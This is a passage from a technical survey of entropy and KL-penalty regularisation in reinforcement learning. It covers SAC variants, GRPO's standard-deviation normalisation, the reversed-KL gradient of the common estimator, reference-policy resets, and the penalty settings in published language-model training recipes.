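| TD3 | 5,632 | 6,184 | 3,569 | 5,238 |
| PPO | 6,869 | 6,157 | 2,647 | 4,832 |

Part of the gain comes from a lower entropy target. On Humanoid and Walker2d, DSAC-E's entropy budget corresponds to 20 times the usual negative target. Giving DSAC-T the same target on Humanoid raised its return from 10,829 to 11,455. Separating the two critics raised it to 11,786, and using a budget for the whole run raised it to 12,542. The whole-run budget therefore accounts for a little under half of the improvement.

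A target 20 times the usual one requires an average entropy of −20 per action dimension. An unsquashed Gaussian with that entropy would have a standard deviation of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The best result on Humanoid therefore came from a setting that requires almost no randomness at the end of training. A target 30 times the usual one lowered DSAC-E's return to 11,747. Requiring less entropy cannot lower the best attainable return, so the drop must come from training. Zhan and colleagues attribute it to reduced exploration.

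The theoretical argument is weaker than the experiments. It shows that a smaller entropy budget raises an upper bound on the return, which does not imply that the return itself rises.

### A poor optimum or poor training

One can compute the regularised optimum, π_β, for the toy task and the five-position chain and see that it is bad, but nobody can do this for a quadrotor. When SAC gets a low return there, π_β may be a poor policy or SAC may have failed to find it, and one can't tell which from the return alone.

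Comparing SAC with PPO does not isolate the effect of the entropy bonus, because the two also differ in how they reuse data, estimate values and update the policy. The simplified Quadrotor does not isolate it either, because controlling four rotors instead of two demands more precision and is also harder to learn. AdaEnt and SACLite offer closer comparisons, but each changes both the objective and the course of training. The plain critic in the Vehicle test estimated returns under SAC's current policy, so its estimates show that SAC missed a better action, but not what the exact optimal policy for the regularised objective would have done. In BipedalWalker, the objective and the course of training may both explain the splits, which may have been close to optimal at the initial β, and the robot was stuck in them by the time β had fallen.

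Measuring the regularised objective would help show whether training or the objective causes SAC's lower task return. One could run SAC's policy and PPO's policy in the same environment and add β times the accumulated entropy to the task return of each. If PPO's policy scored higher even with the bonus, SAC would have failed to maximise its own objective, and training would be the cause. If SAC's policy scored higher with the bonus but lower without it, the objective would be the more likely cause. One could also start SAC from PPO's solution, with an accurate critic and β held fixed. If the policy slowly drifted away from that solution, with the regularised objective rising and the task return falling, this would show that the bonus favours the worse policy.

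## KL penalties in language-model training

Researchers do not know the task optimum for a language model, so they cannot measure its return loss directly. Instead, they train the same model several times, with the KL penalty kept, weakened, reset or removed, and compare the scores. The comparison is clearest when a program can check the model's answers, as in mathematics with known solutions or code with tests.

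A difference in scores still depends on how close training came to π_β and how well the model's new skills carry over from training problems to test problems, as well as on return loss. A run without a penalty also doesn't show what π\* would score. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the competition problems of the MATH dataset without any penalty. In the categories where the model had started below 20%, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% over 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. A different regulariser, which discourages large gradients, prevented this decline and ended at 57.6% overall, compared with 54.8% without a penalty. The run without a penalty was therefore at least 2.8 points short of what the model could reach.

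Most of these experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each prompt, it samples a group of responses and computes each one's advantage as its reward minus the group's average. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, a step the variant Dr. GRPO omits. Every token of a response receives the same advantage, and the KL penalty is usually a separate term in the loss.

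### With and without the penalty

In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with Dr. GRPO, once with a KL penalty (β = 0.001) and once without. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | Before training | β = 0.001 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 69.22 | 84.53 | 84.69 |
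| GSM-Symbolic (variants with new numbers) | 46.76 | 67.66 | 69.72 |
| MATH | 56.89 | 67.31 | 68.31 |
| NuminaMath | 24.58 | 33.44 | 33.55 |
| AIME 1983–2024 | 9.97 | 13.93 | 13.61 |
| Average | 41.48 | 53.37 | 53.97 |

Removing the penalty raised the average by 0.6 points. If the two models' errors were independent, the limited number of test questions alone would give that difference a standard error of about 0.57 points, and variation between training runs would add to it. The comparison therefore shows that any effect is small, but not whether removing the penalty helps or hurts.

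By the log-odds formula for yes/no rewards, a KL penalty coefficient of 0.001 makes the odds of success under π_β e^{1000} times those under the reference model. The exact theory therefore predicts that the return loss is effectively zero on any problem the reference model solves even occasionally.

Han and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other rewards. When the reward included a bonus for short answers, removing the penalty raised average accuracy by 0.18 points. When it included a bonus for answers that depend closely on the question, removing the penalty lowered accuracy by 0.82 points and made responses 7% shorter. Accuracy is only part of the reward in both cases, so lower accuracy does not show that the return fell.

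Ackermann and colleagues found a much larger effect in one of their models. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K using Dr. GRPO, with either a KL penalty of β = 0.05 or no penalty. The 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 44.2% with the penalty and 52.1% without it, averaged over three seeds. The standard deviations were 1.2 and 0.3 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 72.4% with the penalty and 72.9% without it.

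The size of β does not explain this if the model reaches π_β. A correct answer earned 2 points, so π_β multiplies the odds of success by e^{40}. The smaller model started at 3% accuracy, so its π_β would fail less than once in 10¹⁵ attempts. The penalty must have slowed learning, hurt performance on new problems, or pulled the model toward something other than π_β. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune β for this task. Their reward also included up to 3 points for formatting, which does not count toward accuracy.

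The two studies show that a KL penalty can lower accuracy by several points in a training run of ordinary length. They offer little evidence that a weak penalty lowers accuracy much because its optimum is poor.

### When the penalty starts to hold training back

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for resets. An NVIDIA team used its method, also called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that already wrote long chains of reasoning. They trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with β = 0.0001 and 16 responses per prompt.

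As training went on, the KL term came to dominate the loss and the updates to the policy shrank. When the team simply continued their first run, scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. In other runs, progress stalled and the divergence from the reference policy jumped. The team responded by resetting the reference policy and clearing the optimiser's memory of past gradients, which they call a hard reset. Validation scores then rose again. Over eight runs with several resets, the model gained 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

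Most of these runs do not isolate the effect of the reset, because the team also added data, changed the reward, doubled the number of responses per prompt or lengthened the context. The second run comes closest, because it kept the first run's settings and changed only the reference and the optimiser's state. Scores kept improving, but clearing the optimiser's state can stabilise a run by itself. Restarting the optimiser while keeping the old reference would separate the two effects.

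It is also unclear how such a weak penalty could hold a model back. Under the coverage bound, the return loss is at most β log(1/p), which is 0.002 even if the starting model solves a problem once in a billion tries. However, the bound assumes that the network can raise the probability of correct responses without changing anything else. A real network may change its style everywhere as it learns. If it drifts by 0.05 per token (in KL divergence) over a response of 8,000 tokens, the total divergence is 400 and the penalty is 0.04, which is enough to cancel a small gain in accuracy. Resetting the reference removes that accumulated penalty.

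In GRPO, the KL term can be the largest part of the loss even when its gradient is smaller than the reward term's. Advantages sum to zero within each group, so on fresh samples the reward term is close to zero however much the model is learning. Comparing the sizes of the two gradients would show whether the penalty was blocking progress.

The NVIDIA team kept a KL penalty to limit the loss of entropy in the model's outputs. Under GRPO with no penalty, entropy fell steeply early in training and stayed low, and a penalty coefficient of 0.0001 reduced the fall. Low entropy is a problem for GRPO in particular, because it learns from differences in reward within a group of responses, and identical responses have none. In *Scaling Up RL*, the team suggest that the arguments for dropping the penalty apply mainly to base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, whereas they started from a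 model that already reasoned well.

### Lowering β against resetting the reference

If resets helped only by weakening the effective penalty, keeping the original reference and lowering the penalty to β/i in stage i should work equally well. The two methods have the same optimum at every stage, provided each stage converges.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this with Pythia 1B, a small open model, on summarising Reddit posts. They trained the reward model on preferences generated by a larger "gold" reward model, which they also used to evaluate the summaries. The β/i schedule gave clearly better gold scores than any constant β, and resets every 200 gradient steps gave better scores still.

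They also compared the learned and gold rewards in a run with resets at β = 0.3 and a run without resets at β = 0.06. By step 1,200 the run with resets had gone through six stages, which corresponds to a single penalty of 0.05. The learned reward, which training was maximising, was about the same in both runs, but the gold reward was much higher with resets.

Return loss is measured on the reward that the policy was trained on, and the two methods agreed on that reward, as they should under the exact theory. The advantage of resets appeared in the gap between the learned and gold rewards. Ackermann and colleagues attribute it to flatter optima. In their explanation, the gradient shrinks within each stage once the reward has levelled off, and the learned reward is more accurate for policies at these flatter optima. That would be a benefit of resets when the reward is faulty, but it is weak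 evidence about tasks with a correct reward.

The experiment also does not test the coverage-collapse theorem, in which ordinary gradient ascent loses the best response under a weak fixed penalty. This failure would lower the training reward too. A direct test would repeat the schedule-versus-reset comparison with a checkable reward, using the same number of steps and the same treatment of the optimiser's state in both arms.

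### What dividing by the standard deviation does to β

The calculations so far assume that training approaches π_β. With GRPO this is often untrue, because common implementations follow the gradient of a different objective.

One cause is the division by the standard deviation. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0 and the policy currently succeeds with probability q. In a large group the standard deviation is √(q(1−q)), so the division stretches the gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to 1/√(q(1−q)). A policy that training leaves unchanged then satisfies

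$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{q(1-q)}},$$

where p is the reference's success rate. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studies a recursion of this kind and shows that its fixed point has a higher success rate than the reference.

Dividing by √(q(1−q)), which is never more than ½, at least halves the effective β in a large group. In the formula, the effective β falls to zero as q approaches 0 or 1, but real groups are too small for that. A group of G responses with k correct ones raises the log-odds of success by √(k(G−k))/G. Near q = 1, almost every group that contains a mistake contains exactly one, so the average increase is about (1−q)√(G−1), compared with about 1−q without the division. The division therefore multiplies the reward by at most about √(G−1). For 16 responses, the factor is 1.9 when the model succeeds half the time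 and rises to 3.9 as q approaches 0 or 1.

A factor of two to four matters a lot when β is near the value where the success rate changes sharply. If the reference succeeds once in a million tries, the textbook optimum at β = 0.1 succeeds 2.2% of the time. With 16 responses per group and the division, the fixed point fails about once in 70 billion tries, though training would still have to sample a first success to reach it. At β = 0.001, both optima succeed essentially every time, and the division makes no difference to the loss.

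Neither of the controlled comparisons above involves this effect, since both used Dr. GRPO. The formula in *Scaling Up RL* does include the division.

### A KL estimate with the wrong gradient

GRPO estimates the KL divergence from the sampled tokens, because computing it exactly would require summing over the whole vocabulary at every token. The usual estimate for a token is x − log x − 1, where x is the reference's probability for that token divided by the policy's. This estimate is never negative, and its expected value over samples from the policy equals KL(π‖π_ref).

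Training code treats the samples as fixed data when it differentiates the estimate, which gives (1 − x)∇log π for each sample. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the ∇log π term vanishes and the −x∇log π term becomes −Σ π_ref ∇log π, which is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, find that GRPO's penalty essentially corresponds to this reversed divergence and that the resulting policies do not follow the usual exponential formula.

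For a single decision, the policy that maximises E[r] − β KL(π_ref‖π) has the form

$$\pi(a)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\lambda-r(a)},$$

with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Bad actions now lose probability in proportion to β instead of exponentially. The reversed divergence contains −log π(a) for every action, so it acts as a logarithmic barrier, for which the loss is linear in β even on a fixed task. With a yes/no reward the loss is exactly β(1 − p/q).

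| Reference success rate p | β | Loss, textbook optimum | Loss, reversed divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.400 | 0.198 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0045 | 0.099 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0000000014 | 0.040 |
| 0.000001 | 0.2 | 0.99985 | 0.200 |
| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.978 | 0.100 |
| 0.000001 | 0.04 | 0.000014 | 0.040 |

The reversed KL divergence does better than the standard one when the standard optimum has barely moved from a poor reference policy, but far worse when the penalty is so weak that the standard optimum is already close to the task optimum.

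Losses can add up over a long response. Suppose any wrong token ruins the answer, and the reference takes a wrong token with probability w at a given step. The policy's chance of a mistake at that step is then at most about βw/Δ, where Δ is the reward for a correct answer. Summed over the response, these chances come to at most about (β/Δ) log(1/p), where p is the reference's chance of answering correctly. For the smaller model that Ackermann and colleagues trained on GSM8K, with β = 0.05, Δ = 2 and p = 3%, this bound is 9 percentage points. They put the penalty in the loss and used the standard estimator from the TRL software library, so some of their 7.9-point gap may come from the estimator, though slower learning could explain it equally well.

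The reversed divergence also breaks the equivalence between resets and a β/i schedule. For example, with a reference that succeeds half the time and three stages starting from β = 0.3, both methods end with a loss of 0.00005 under the true KL penalty. Under the reversed penalty, the schedule ends at 0.048 and the resets at 0.007, because each reset shrinks the remaining loss by a constant factor while the schedule only divides it by the number of stages. Anyone testing resets on a checkable reward would therefore have to use the correct gradient before drawing conclusions about optimisation dynamics.

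One simple remedy is to subtract β log(π/π_ref) from the reward of each response, so that the policy gradient accounts for the penalty, as PPO-style training often does. Another is to keep the penalty as a separate loss term but compute it as half the squared log-ratio. This is a biased estimate of the divergence, but for a single decision its gradient is correct on average. The plain log-ratio is an unbiased estimate, but when it is used as a loss term its gradient averages to zero, so it adds noise and no penalty.

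### Sums, averages and future tokens

The textbook penalty for a response is the sum of its per-token KL divergences. If a program instead subtracts β times their average from a reward that counts once per response, the effective coefficient on the sum is β/T for a response of T tokens. With β = 0.04 and 1,000 tokens, that is 0.00004. The same total divergence is therefore penalised less in a longer response, which encourages longer ones.

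For responses of equal length, the effective KL penalty in GRPO is the nominal β. GRPO averages the penalty over tokens, but it also gives every token the full advantage and averages those terms, so the two divisions by length cancel in the gradient.

The cancellation fails if a program scales the reward and KL terms differently. The formula published by Han and colleagues divides the reward term by a maximum length, which is 4,096 in their settings if it is the response limit, but does not divide the KL term. If the KL term is the divergence of the whole response, β = 0.001 is equivalent to a penalty of about 4.1. If it is an average per token, the effective value is 0.005 for responses of about 760 tokens. If the code divides both terms by the same length, the effective value is 0.001. The largest value is implausible because, with rewards between 0 and 1, π_β can improve on its reference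 by at most 1/(4β), which is 6 points at β = 4.1, and the model gained 12.

A penalty in the loss also differs from the textbook objective in that it adjusts each token's probability only for the divergence at that token, ignoring the divergence that the choice will lead to later. SACLite treats entropy the same way, keeping the bonus in the policy update but dropping it from the estimated values. Suppose the first token of a response chooses between two approaches that the reference picks equally often, and that the reference then succeeds 10% of the time with one and 1% with the other. At β = 0.1 the textbook optimum prefers the easier approach by 10 to 1, because the harder one needs a larger departure from the reference later on. If each token has only its own penalty, with the correct KL gradient, both approaches end up succeeding more than 99% of the time and the preference is only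 1.04 to 1. The two policies have nearly the same return but produce different mixes of solutions.

### A KL term without a fixed reference

Some methods use a KL term for a different purpose. In *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a single model writes reasoning in two modes, seeing only the question in one and also the correct answer in the other. The reward for a piece of reasoning is the log-probability the model assigns to the correct answer after it. The KL term penalises the divergence from a token-by-token mixture of the two modes to the question-only mode. Both distributions come from the model being trained, so the penalty does not tie the model to its starting point.

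At β = 1, such a penalty does not sacrifice task performance. By the one-step identity, the maximum of reward minus penalty is the logarithm of the probability that the question-only mode answers correctly, which is the quantity to improve. With a weaker penalty, the maximum overstates this quantity. Suppose 1% of the question-only reasoning makes the correct answer certain and the rest gives it a 10% chance. The question-only mode then answers correctly 10.9% of the time, but at β = 0.1 the maximum corresponds to 63%. The model could reach that maximum in training by writing reasoning that it would hardly ever produce without seeing the answer.

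Wen and colleagues raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B over nine benchmarks from 37.8% to 50.2%. When they drew 90% of the reasoning from the question-only mode, responses became shorter. They suggest that the reward was hard to improve, so training reduced the KL term instead. The KL strength that suits this method is weak evidence of how strongly to hold a model to a fixed reference.

### Published recipes

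Published training recipes differ in whether they use a KL penalty and how strong they make it. The *Nature* version of the DeepSeek-R1 paper (2025) gives β = 0.001 for its first reasoning model and replaces the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. The NVIDIA team used β = 0.0001 and reset the reference when progress stalled. They cite several 2025 recipes, including DAPO, a widely copied variant of GRPO, whose developers argue for removing the penalty because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning will move away from its starting point anyway. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 also dropped the penalty, while those of Kimi K2 kept it for stability.

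These choices do not isolate the effect of the KL penalty, because the recipes also differ in starting model, data, length of training and the limits they place on each update. Developers who drop the penalty often add something else that keeps the policy from changing too fast. DAPO, for instance, loosens the limit on probability increases so that unlikely tokens can become more probable, which slows the fall in entropy. The recipes' values of β are not directly comparable either, since reward scales, normalisation and the treatment of tokens vary.

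The DeepSeek-V3.2 report (2025) comes closest to addressing both the strength of the penalty and its gradient. Its developers multiply the usual KL estimate by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it, which corrects the gradient at each token. They also report that the best strength depends on the subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics.
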